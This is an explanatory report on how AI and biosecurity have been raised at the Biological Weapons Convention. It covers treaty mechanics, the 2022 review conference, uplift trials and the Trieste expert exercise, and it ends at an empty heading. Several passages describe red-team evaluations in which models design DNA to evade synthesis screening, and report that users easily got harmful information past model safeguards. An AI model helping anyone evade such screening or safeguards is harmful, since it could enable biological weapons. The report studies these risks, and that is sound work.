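# Artificial intelligence at the Biological Weapons Convention: how experts and diplomats raised it, and what came of it

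## The treaty and the meetings where science is discussed

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the treaty that bans biological weapons, which are disease-causing organisms and toxins made or kept for hostile use. It opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975, and was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. In *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs counts 189 states parties (countries bound by the treaty) and four states that have signed but not ratified it.

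Since 2022, biosecurity organisations, scientific bodies and some governments have tried to get the convention's members to deal with artificial intelligence (AI). AI may make it easier to produce a dangerous organism, but it may also help to detect one or treat its victims. These groups have had to work through meetings in Geneva where a single objection can stop a decision. The main body for this work is a Working Group that the members created in 2022. As of 5 December 2026, it has one session left, from 7 to 11 December. The annual Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December.

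### What the treaty bans

Under Article I, the core of the BWC, each member undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", in the text reprinted by the National Academies Press. The article also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to put such agents to hostile use. It does not list forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but growing them by the tonne without a peaceful purpose would break the treaty.

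The treaty bans anything biological unless its holder has a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Analysts call this rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), part of a series of daily reports that Richard Guthrie writes from BWC meetings, describes it briefly. Because of the criterion, the ban applies to new scientific developments without amendment and already covers pathogens and toxins that nobody has discovered yet. CBW Events adds that diplomats rarely mention the criterion directly, although analysts widely regard it as the key to what compliance means.

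The criterion depends on purpose, so it is easier to apply to what AI helps produce than to the AI tool itself. Article I covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a toxin designed for hostile use with a biological design tool (an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other parts) is as illegal as one extracted from a plant for the same purpose. The software is neither an agent nor a toxin. To call it "equipment" under Article I, one would have to show that its makers designed it for hostile use, which is difficult when they release it to everyone and the same program may serve both vaccine research and misuse.

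Members can settle what Article I means without rewriting it, provided they all agree. The article does not contain the word "use", for instance. CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022) recounts that in 1996 the members declared that the ban covers use implicitly, since nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it. Members could make a similar declaration about AI, but they would face an older disagreement. In 2022 many delegations thought the existing language on Article I already covered all scientific developments, while others wanted to highlight particular ones. The first view supports technology-neutral wording, which names no particular technology.

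### Peaceful science, and the duty to review it

Under Article X, members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes, and have a right to take part in it. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over how far that promise goes. Some delegations hold that economic sanctions and refusals to license exports of peaceful technology are contrary to Article X. Others point to the difficulty of controlling materials that have peaceful uses but could also be used in a weapons programme. Article III forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons. An advanced biological AI model fits the phrase "scientific and technological information" rather well, so a proposal to restrict access to such models would become part of this dispute.

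Article XII of the treaty called for a conference, five years after entry into force, to review how the treaty was operating. The review "shall take into account any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", according to the text on UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*. The article provides for only one conference, but members have continued to hold them and treat the duty to consider science as applying to each. Article XII does not specify who should examine the science or what should follow.

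By 2025, according to CBW Events, a large number of states parties had accepted that a brief look at scientific developments every five years was not enough. It gave AI as an example. The field has clearly advanced, and some of the implications are plain, but others have yet to emerge, and working them out takes more than noticing the advance.

### No organisation, no inspectors, no science board

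The Chemical Weapons Convention, a related treaty from the 1990s, has its own organisation in The Hague, with inspectors and a scientific advisory board. The BWC has none of these. Helen Clark, the former prime minister of New Zealand, told delegates in August 2025 that it lacked "an independent verification mechanism, sustainable funding and dedicated technical capacity".

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Russia tried both in 2022, with allegations about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The consultative meeting reached no consensus on an outcome, and the Security Council rejected Russia's draft resolution. Members also file yearly returns, known as confidence-building measures, which give some information about their biological activities. CBW Events reported a record 95 returns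 by the opening of the 2022 conference, when the convention had 184 members.

In 1994, a Special Conference of BWC members set up an Ad Hoc Group, which went on to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The protocol was meant to strengthen the BWC, above all with verification, meaning methods for checking whether states keep to their obligations. By 2001 the group had two draft texts, both full of compromises. The United States then rejected the group's work, including both drafts, and the talks stopped. Several non-aligned states also objected to how one of the drafts was put together, according to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). Nobody has cancelled the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and some states still call for a return to it. Some delegations regard voluntary transparency measures as a distraction from a full verification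 system.

Instead, the treaty has the Implementation Support Unit. Members created this small secretariat after their 2006 conference, inside UNODA's Geneva branch, to give the meetings administrative support and help states carry out the treaty, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) lists the people who served a meeting of 137 delegations: a chief, a deputy chief, one political affairs officer, two assistants, a consultant and four interns. The unit's mandate is renewable and currently runs to 2027. In 2022 some states wanted to make it open-ended, but others blocked the idea, arguing that a future binding agreement should replace the unit.

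Members share the cost of meetings and staff according to the UN's scale of assessments, and two-thirds of them pay less than US$1,000 a year. On the last day of the 2022 conference, the unit told delegates that under the new programme a country then paying $7,000 would owe roughly $8,000 the next year, according to CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). UN rules require the funds to be in hand before a meeting can take place, so late payment can put a session at risk.

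### How the meetings work, and who may speak

The treaty's members make their main decisions at Review Conferences, which are due at least every five years. The pandemic delayed the ninth from 2021 to the end of 2022, and the tenth must take place by 2027. At each one, members also agree on a programme of meetings to hold before the next, which diplomats call the intersessional programme. Before 2022 it consisted of Meetings of Experts, one of them on science, and an annual Meeting of States Parties to which they reported. The 2022 conference formally regretted that there had been no consensus on the experts' deliberations or on any possible outcomes. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who had chaired the 2018 Meeting of States Parties, told the conference that the programme had produced a good deal of substance but "very little on making effective use of that substance".

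The 2022 conference put the annual meeting in charge of managing the programme, including budgets and organisation. Delegations disagree about whether it can also make substantive decisions. The broader view has a precedent from 2016, when the Review Conference could not agree on a programme and left the task to the 2017 meeting, which adopted one. The disagreement matters for AI because the subject changes quickly, and if only a Review Conference can make such decisions, a question raised in early 2023 has to wait until 2027.

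States parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a measure without giving a reason. The French chair of the 2019 annual meeting listed the proposals experts had made that year so that later meetings could take them up, but one delegation blocked the list's publication as an official document and gave no explanation.

A participant's right to speak depends on its status. States parties can speak, take part in decisions and submit working papers, the numbered documents that enter the official record. States that have signed but not ratified the treaty can make statements but cannot take part in decisions. Observers rank below them and include states outside the treaty, UN bodies, and agencies such as the World Health Organization and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Non-governmental organisations and research institutes rank last. In 2022, 48 of them attended. They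 had an informal session on the third day, with one joint statement and then twelve from single organisations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a biosafety centre at Tianjin University. Otherwise they meet delegates in the corridors or at side events, which are talks and panels held alongside the official meeting but not included in its record.

This access can be withdrawn. During the general debate in 2022, a NATO representative raised Russian disinformation about Ukraine, and Russia objected that the rules gave observer organisations no right to make oral statements. The conference never settled whether they had that right. Three days later, under a procedural compromise, everyone outside the state parties' delegations had to leave before delegates discussed future work. CBW Events compared this to BWC meetings two decades earlier, when the United States had asked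 for closed sessions. An AI expert who wants a proposal in the official record must usually persuade a government to submit it.

### What the 2022 conference decided

Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, called the Ninth Review Conference a cliffhanger. Its main product was the Working Group, which has the task of developing measures, possibly legally binding ones, to strengthen the treaty. Paragraph 8 of the decisions gives it seven topics:

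- (a) cooperation and assistance under Article X
- (b) scientific and technological developments relevant to the treaty
- (c) confidence-building and transparency
- (d) compliance and verification
- (e) national implementation
- (f) assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, which concerns help for a state that a breach has put in danger
- (g) organisation, institutions and finance

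The group was given 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026, 60 in all, and was asked to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. It did not, and its last five meeting days are 7 to 11 December 2026. The group can only make recommendations, in a report that again needs consensus. The report goes to the next Review Conference, or to a Special Conference if members ask for one sooner.

In two further paragraphs, the conference promises new bodies. Paragraph 18 concerns a cooperation mechanism to support Article X, and paragraph 19 a science advisory mechanism to review developments and advise the members. Both begin with the same strange phrase, that the conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing a mechanism", and both leave it to the Working Group to recommend how. Paragraph 19 has nothing on who would sit on the science body, how it would choose its subjects or who would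 pay for it. It is what remains of a longer text that was cut down during the final week, as the daily reports from CBW Events record.

| Draft, December 2022 | Science body | New secretariat posts |
|---|---|---|
| Night of Sunday 11th | "Scientific Advisory Process" on a hybrid model | Four, one of them a science officer |
| Morning of Wednesday 14th | "Scientific Advisory Board", still hybrid, many details gone | Two, one of them a science officer |
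| Thursday 15th, 5.30 pm | "Scientific Advisory Group" with a smaller "Scientific Reporting Committee" | Two, one of them a science officer |
| Friday 16th, adopted text | A mechanism for the Working Group to develop | One, with no stated tasks |

"Hybrid" here meant a forum open to experts from every member, with some of the work going to a smaller panel.

Almost every delegation that spoke about science in the opening debate favoured some kind of standing review, so hostility to scientific advice does not explain the result. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Ninth Review Conference 2022* (2022) lists designs for such a review from Switzerland, Russia, North Macedonia, and Canada and Germany jointly. The science body ran into trouble because it was part of a package, and in a package each side compares what it gets with what the others get. Some delegates complained of an imbalance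 between the science proposal and the one on cooperation. Iran had said early on that any science review "should have tangible results for developing states".

On the Wednesday of the last week, Iran rejected most of the forward-looking part of the draft. When CBW Events asked the delegation why, it immediately answered "unilateral coercive measures", the usual diplomatic term for sanctions. Iran had also struck out the substance of the 2016 outcome, arguing then that a busy programme of meetings would make governments too comfortable with the status quo and weaken the push for a binding agreement. Neither argument has much to do with the merits of a science panel.

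Each cut removed explanation from the drafts, and delegations began to ask how the separate parts of the science review were supposed to fit together. On Thursday evening negotiators worked on the cooperation and science sections side by side. The science section lost text, while the cooperation section stayed mostly intact at that stage. At 11.10 pm the talks moved to a small room with far fewer people, and the account, written from outside the room, does not show who insisted on which deletions after that. By Friday evening each section was down to two sentences. CBW Events called the method "consensus by deletion", combined with "consensus by deferral" because the hard choices were left to the Working Group. That group also works by consensus, and CBW Events asked at the time whether the same difficulties would reappear there.

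### AI in the 2022 documents

AI played no visible part in these quarrels. The United Nations document does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning, either in its decisions or in the titles of the 65 working papers it lists. AI does not come up in the daily reports that CBW Events published during the conference either.

The 2022 conference's final document does not mention AI, and it contains no agreed assessment of gene editing or any other specific technology. Final documents usually include an article-by-article review of the treaty, where members record their views on science. Russia refused the draft of that review on the last day, and the conference president dropped it.

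This baseline covers only what the members agreed, not all the material available to them. The Implementation Support Unit had compiled a background paper on new scientific developments from information that governments sent in. UNODA's *Scientific and Technological Developments* describes a two-day conference that UNODA and an Indian defence institute held in New Delhi in October 2022 to review relevant science ahead of the Geneva meeting. Documents of this kind inform delegates but don't commit members to anything, so AI could appear in them without any member having agreed to what was written about it.

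OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the third day of the conference. Sixteen days later, the members set the Working Group's mandate for the next four years. The most direct way to raise AI under that mandate was through topic (b), whose general wording neither mentions AI nor excludes it.

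## What delegates were told about AI and biological weapons, and the evidence for it

The 2022 final document did not mention AI. On 17 August 2026, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the Working Group, used his opening remarks to draw delegates' attention to recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature. He saw both "new security challenges" and "important opportunities for scientific and medical progress" in this, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group's last session in a video address on 7 December that AI risked dramatically increasing the threat from biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

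Short statements like these combine several claims that rest on different evidence. One is that language models, the general AI systems behind chatbots, give expert help to people who would otherwise lack it. Another is that biological design tools could produce agents or toxins that do not exist in nature. Delegates have also heard that AI weakens existing safeguards, such as the screening of DNA orders, and that it speeds up vaccines, detection and disease surveillance.

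Some delegates have had longer introductions to the subject. In 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, asked experts at an exercise in Trieste to consider AI's effects on biosecurity and international cooperation. On 5 February 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and the treaty's secretariat held an online briefing, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*, on how the most advanced AI systems are changing biological research.

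### Expert help for people without training

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that some successors to its o3 model would probably reach the high-risk level of its safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was concerned about "novice uplift", meaning that people with limited scientific knowledge would become able to make dangerous weapons. Much of the evidence at the time came from written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work, and the few hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer.

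Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks.

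| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the small difference between the groups on that measure means very little. The AI group did better at growing cells, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among regular attenders the difference was significant, but that comparison leaves out the people who gave up, which makes it a little less reliable.

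The researchers then pooled the results for all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered that chance, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stalled, and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The participants' chat records help explain the modest effect. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures, but they often made mistakes when they had to analyse genetic sequences or recommend materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

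The effect was far larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one task each, either with AI or without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

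Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result does not show how novices with AI compare with experts who have more time. Participants also knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions online. More surprisingly, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could.

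*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls these two trials the most rigorous attempts yet to ground the debate in evidence. Their results are compatible. A model can supply knowledge and reasoning that a novice lacks, which is most of what a computer-based problem requires. In the laboratory, the novice still has to keep cells alive and notice when an experiment is going wrong.

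Both trials used models from 2025, and developers now rate their products as more capable. In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company offers only to vetted users, and a version with more safeguards for the general public. A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known biological or chemical weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

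Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as meeting that threshold, though the company says it is hard to be fully confident. The model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions, where experts average 0.221. Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe low but "still not negligible" with its safeguards in place. Its tests examined knowledge, planning and design, so they do not overturn the laboratory result, but they make it unwise to quote the 2025 trial as a measure of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

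### New agents and toxins

The reports that the Chair mentioned were probably about a study published in the journal *Science* ten days earlier. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, used two AI models to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Kovac describes the method in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. The models work much like language models, but the researchers had trained them on the genomes of more than two million bacteriophages. Using one natural bacteriophage as a template, the models generated nearly 300 complete new genomes, of which 16 proved viable. The new viruses killed bacteria, including strains that had become resistant to the original virus.

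Scientists had made new genes before, but a whole genome is harder to design because its genes affect one another and a single bad change can stop the virus from working. The study settles a narrow question by showing that AI can design a working virus not found in nature.

The study provides much less evidence about viruses that infect people. The researchers chose a virus with a small genome and worked from a known template, and about 95% of the designs failed. They had also excluded data on viruses dangerous to humans from the models' training. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, praised that precaution in a commentary that Kovac quotes. They warned that further training could partly undo it, although nobody yet knows how easily or how completely. The study did not cover toxins.

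The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US-based security organisation, confirms that Article I already covers such viruses if someone makes them for hostile purposes (NTI, 2025). Inglesby and Hanke are concerned with oversight of the research and the tools, and they suggest policies from bodies such as the US National Institutes of Health and the World Health Organization.

General language models are also becoming useful for design. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it could replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, did not cross this threshold, but that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The company thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

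Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty. The biologists who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading expert's.

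Another exercise gave more cause for concern. Five teams, each with a biologist and people skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. The sample was small and the plans were untested, but the exercise suggests that AI can make up for a good deal of missing specialist knowledge.

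The model also made errors that could ruin a project. Reviewers found calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model tended to return to the same design whatever they asked. People who knew how to challenge its answers caught more of these errors, so the most capable users may gain the most from it.

Anthropic is judging its own product here. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the September assessment, urged the company to develop new tests with outside partners, run more of its tests with people, and conduct independent risk assessments. BWC delegates have a particular reason to want independent assessments, since a government that distrusts the United States is unlikely to accept an American company's word about the risk.

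### DNA orders and other safeguards

Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can check orders against known dangerous sequences. The fear is that AI will help someone disguise a dangerous order. There is less evidence for this than for the previous two claims.

Anthropic tested its models with an evaluation from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The models had to design DNA that would pass a company's screening and still work as intended. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten targets. Anthropic required success on all ten before it would record even a low level of concern. Anthropic concluded that its models can get past certain screening criteria but cannot do the whole task reliably.

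It also says the test's automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not, and Anthropic plans to stop using it. The result therefore supports a fairly weak version of the claim, that screening companies should expect AI-assisted attempts to evade them, but does not show that screening has failed.

AI developers have their own safeguards, which refuse or block dangerous requests. In the 2025 trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be put to harmful use despite these safeguards. Developers have since added restrictions. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The announcement shows that monitoring can catch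 some users, but not how many it misses.

### Medicine and defence

The abilities that cause concern are also useful to medicine. The Stanford and Arc researchers wanted to treat antibiotic-resistant infections, which kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a single bacteriophage, but resisting a mixture of genetically distinct ones would be harder. The 16 new viruses could be a starting point for such a treatment.

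Language models can improve everyday laboratory work too. Working with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, OpenAI tested whether its GPT-5 model could make a standard laboratory procedure more efficient. Over several rounds of experiments, the model proposed changes and used the results to refine them. SIPRI (2026) argues that AI could help strengthen the ban on biological weapons.

These early-stage results did not measure whether vaccines reached patients sooner or health services detected outbreaks earlier, so the claim about benefits, like the claim about danger, relies partly on extrapolation. The possible benefits still matter when judging safeguards, because a filter that blocks harmful uses will sometimes block beneficial ones too. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026, when it was trying to make its biology filters less restrictive, that the two are often hard to tell apart. Blocking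 beneficial uses could feed the dispute over Article X.

### How large is the risk?

Sceptics can draw most of their evidence from the trials. Access to AI did not raise the share of novices who completed the core laboratory work. The pooled estimate of its benefit was modest and compatible with no benefit. Hong and colleagues also gave every participant a safe, equipped laboratory with the necessary materials in stock. Someone planning an attack would have to obtain all this without attracting attention, then produce a dangerous agent in quantity and find a way to use it. A chatbot can give advice on these problems, but it cannot supply equipment or practical skill.

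One reply is that the models have improved since that trial. In the same August 2026 post, Anthropic reported that its Fable 5 model outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that the model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. People may also get better at using the models, since the models alone often beat the novices in the computer-based trial.

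A more serious objection to the sceptics is that the trial tested complete novices, who are probably not the people most likely to succeed in making a biological weapon. Someone with several years of laboratory training already has much of the hands-on skill that the participants lacked, and is more likely to notice a model's mistakes. The trial cannot show how much AI would help that person. The result also doesn't mean that novices are harmless, since five of them completed the core tasks using only the internet.

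The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which supports the sceptics' view that laboratory skill is one of several obstacles. Removing part of that obstacle could still matter a great deal, because a single outbreak could do enormous harm.

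There is strong evidence that AI helps novices perform better on biological problems at a computer, but only weak evidence that it enables them to finish difficult laboratory work. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models and people who already have some training would do more to settle the dispute than another written test.

### States, individuals and what the treaty can reach

The BWC binds states and applies to a terrorist group or a lone scientist only indirectly, through Article IV, which requires each member to prohibit and prevent banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. Diplomats call this national implementation. Whether an individual's use of AI breaks the law therefore depends on what each country has enacted and can enforce.

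The claim about novices mainly concerns individuals and small groups. A government with a weapons programme can hire trained biologists, so it gains little from a chatbot that explains the basics. DNA screening also mainly affects individuals, who usually have to buy DNA, whereas a state can make its own. If individuals and small groups are the most pressing danger, the useful measures are laws on DNA sales, laboratory security and perhaps AI models themselves. The treaty can be used to press members to adopt such laws and to help them do so. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that the convention's effectiveness has always depended on national implementation as well as its text.

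For now, the risk of new agents comes more from states, because turning hundreds of computer designs into working viruses takes money, skilled staff and a good laboratory. Anthropic's higher threshold describes a well-resourced team that lacks one rare specialist, which could be a state programme or a rich private group. A government that used AI in this way to make a weapon would directly breach the treaty, but the other members would have no inspectors to detect the breach.

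The users whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026 show how the two kinds of risk can overlap. They included state-backed research groups and individual scientists, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). State backing does not prove that a government wanted a weapon, and Anthropic claimed only that the work could support one. Anthropic, a private company, noticed the activity using records that no BWC body has a right to see, so a government making a formal complaint about such a case would probably need the company's evidence to persuade anyone.

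Some critics doubt that an international agreement is the right response to either kind of risk. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". People who share that view may still think the danger is serious, and even those who think it modest may want BWC members to examine it regularly.

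## How biosecurity experts brought AI to the meetings

Most people who study AI and biology work for universities, research institutes, charities or companies, none of which has a vote in Geneva. They have tried to reach the voting delegates in several ways, which differ in who listens and whether anything enters the official record.

| Route | Who hears it | Does it enter the official record? |
|---|---|---|
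| Side event | Delegates who come before the morning session or over lunch, sometimes with an online audience | No |
| Spoken statement by a non-governmental organisation | Delegates who stay for an informal session | Not as part of the formal debate |
| Written contribution by a non-governmental organisation | Delegates who choose to read it | Not as a working paper |
| Online briefing run with the Implementation Support Unit | Delegates and others who join online | No |
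| Seat on a national delegation | The whole meeting, including closed talks | Yes, if the government makes a formal statement or submits a paper |
| Informal dialogue | Invited participants | Only if a government takes up the result |

A seat on a delegation is the most valuable of these and probably the hardest to get. In August 2026 CBW Events noted that some delegations had only one person available most of the time, and a government that sends one diplomat is unlikely to send an AI specialist as well. A sponsorship programme helps a little. It brought 33 experts from developing countries to that session, with money from Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

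Some scientists have also had roles in the Working Group itself. Peter Babigumira Ahabwe, from Uganda's Emergency Health Operations Centre, was one of three Friends of the Chair on science. The Chair asks these Friends to look for common ground on a topic.

Governments themselves submitted few papers on science. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025) reports that between the Review Conferences of 2016 and 2022, only twelve states and the non-aligned group submitted working papers on scientific topics or science advice. Five states parties had submitted eight such papers to the Working Group since August 2023.

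### Russia's objections to observers

Every annual meeting since the 2022 conference has stalled over what role observers may play. Russia objects to the proposed arrangements, and without agreement on them the meeting cannot adopt its rules of procedure. Without rules, it can do little more than schedule the next year's work.

This happened in 2023 and 2024. In December 2025 the meeting's chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended proceedings for 20 minutes to look for a way round the problem. Ninety minutes later, delegates heard that the meeting would again deal only with procedure. About a dozen delegations then spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events. South Africa warned on behalf of the African members that a lack of substantive discussion could reduce confidence in the treaty.

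The meeting opened and closed on the same day, and the dispute kept both governments and observers from speaking. Delegations submitted their planned speeches in writing, and the meeting's list of working papers reached 44.

The Working Group has been more welcoming. Observers were free to attend all of its informal consultations in August 2025, at least up to the 21st. In one of them, delegates discussed who should take part in a future group on verification. Russia remarked that people from non-governmental organisations had stayed to listen and had submitted more written material for the session than the states parties had. Richard Guthrie, who attends as a non-governmental observer, included the remark in his daily report without giving a count of his own. The remark is plausible, since his reports describe only three working papers from states at that session, two of them Russian. However,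 delegations do not have to respond to documents from outside, so submitting more of them does not mean having more influence. Other delegations wanted experts to contribute in person as well, for example by joining interactive meetings.

The argument has since spread to the bodies that members hope to create. In February 2026, delegates considered whether large donors to a cooperation fund could observe the group that would steer it, and Russia repeated its objection. Under that week's draft rules for the science advisory mechanism, observers could attend its closed meetings only with the chair's prior written approval. The draft would also let a state send an observer to a meeting of the larger science body if it had no expert there.

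Every observer would have to be a citizen of a BWC member state. Australia noted that some observers would come from bodies such as the World Health Organization. CBW Events recorded no answer to the question of whether the BWC should dictate the nationality of another organisation's expert. The BWC has 189 members, so the citizenship rule would exclude few people. The approval rule matters more because it would let one person decide which outside groups could attend.

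### The Trieste exercise

The InterAcademy Partnership decided to show delegates how a science body might work. With the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, it rehearsed the hybrid model that negotiators had considered in 2022, which combined an open forum with a smaller panel. The organisers chose AI as the test question. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) gives the fullest account of the exercise.

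The open forum met online on 14 November 2023 to narrow the questions for the panel. The panel of 38 experts from 32 countries met in Trieste on 27 and 28 February 2024, and 20 observers followed online. All five of the UN's regional groups were represented. Both meetings were by invitation, although the first took the place of a forum open to every member. Both followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

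Peter McGrath of the InterAcademy Partnership chaired the Trieste meeting, and Ahabwe was one of four vice-chairs. The two rapporteurs came from the Pasteur Institute of Iran and an Argentine organisation. Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory acted as the body's science adviser. Scientists from Iran and the United States therefore helped run the same exercise, though as invited experts they could not commit their governments to anything.

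The meeting began with three briefings. Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg explained the treaty's norms and the questions AI raised for them. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria described how South Africans use AI to monitor pests and manage disease. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham covered the abilities and limits of language models, biological design tools and automated laboratories, drawing on a 2023 NTI report.

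After a general discussion, the participants split into two groups to answer the same four questions. Two questions were about how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and the other two were about how it could help or harm security. The groups then reported back, and everyone reviewed a draft report.

#### What the experts found

The participants thought AI-assisted protein design was immediately relevant to the treaty. The same methods that produce drugs could yield highly toxic proteins, or infectious ones such as prions. AI might also help someone redesign a known pathogen to cross between species. But an AI tool produces only digital output, and turning a design into biological material still takes a laboratory, production equipment and skilled people. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

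The participants also found uses for AI in carrying out the treaty. It could help investigators trace the source of an attack, or summarise members' confidence-building returns if governments agreed to put them in a shared digital space. It might also pick out patterns that suggest secret purchases of equipment or materials. The participants doubted that such monitoring could establish intent, a serious limitation because the treaty bans things according to their purpose. They also worried about its effect on privacy and human rights.

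The participants also listed the danger that people could use AI to produce research papers with false data and so spread mistaken beliefs about biological threats. They regarded targeted disinformation as a tangible problem that could damage the response to an outbreak and confidence that states were keeping to the treaty.

Some of the technical findings soon became outdated. The experts wrote that the protein design tools of early 2024 did not extend to more complex systems such as viruses and microbes. By August 2026, the researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute had used models trained on whole genomes to design working bacteriophages. A report written once every five years would have been out of date for about half that time. The experts had warned that the limits might loosen and had called for a continuous review of AI.

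#### Where they differed

Participants in different discussions disagreed about whether AI would narrow or widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Some expected it to help poorer countries generate, share and analyse information, while others expected the gap to grow because using AI well takes money and expertise. According to the report, the optimistic discussion considered access to the tools but not the cost of adopting and maintaining them. The pessimistic view is therefore better supported, at least for countries that receive software and nothing else.

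Opinions also differed on access to data. Openness would let others check whether a dataset was suitable for training a model, but some information is sensitive, and critical data need protection against tampering. Some worried that too much regulation could harm biosecurity, while others might see controls on access as a barrier to international cooperation. This disagreement resembles the long-running dispute over Article X.

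Participants had some doubt about how much attention AI deserved. They noted that worry about AI could draw effort away from more probable dangers, since traditional biological threats remain and may be easier for an attacker to carry out.

They agreed more on what to do next, and generally thought a temporary working group might be useful for examining selected risks and benefits. A science body could keep AI as a standing agenda item and help prepare a primer for governments on what the tools can do and what it takes to turn a digital design into something physical.

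#### The limits of the exercise, and what became of the report

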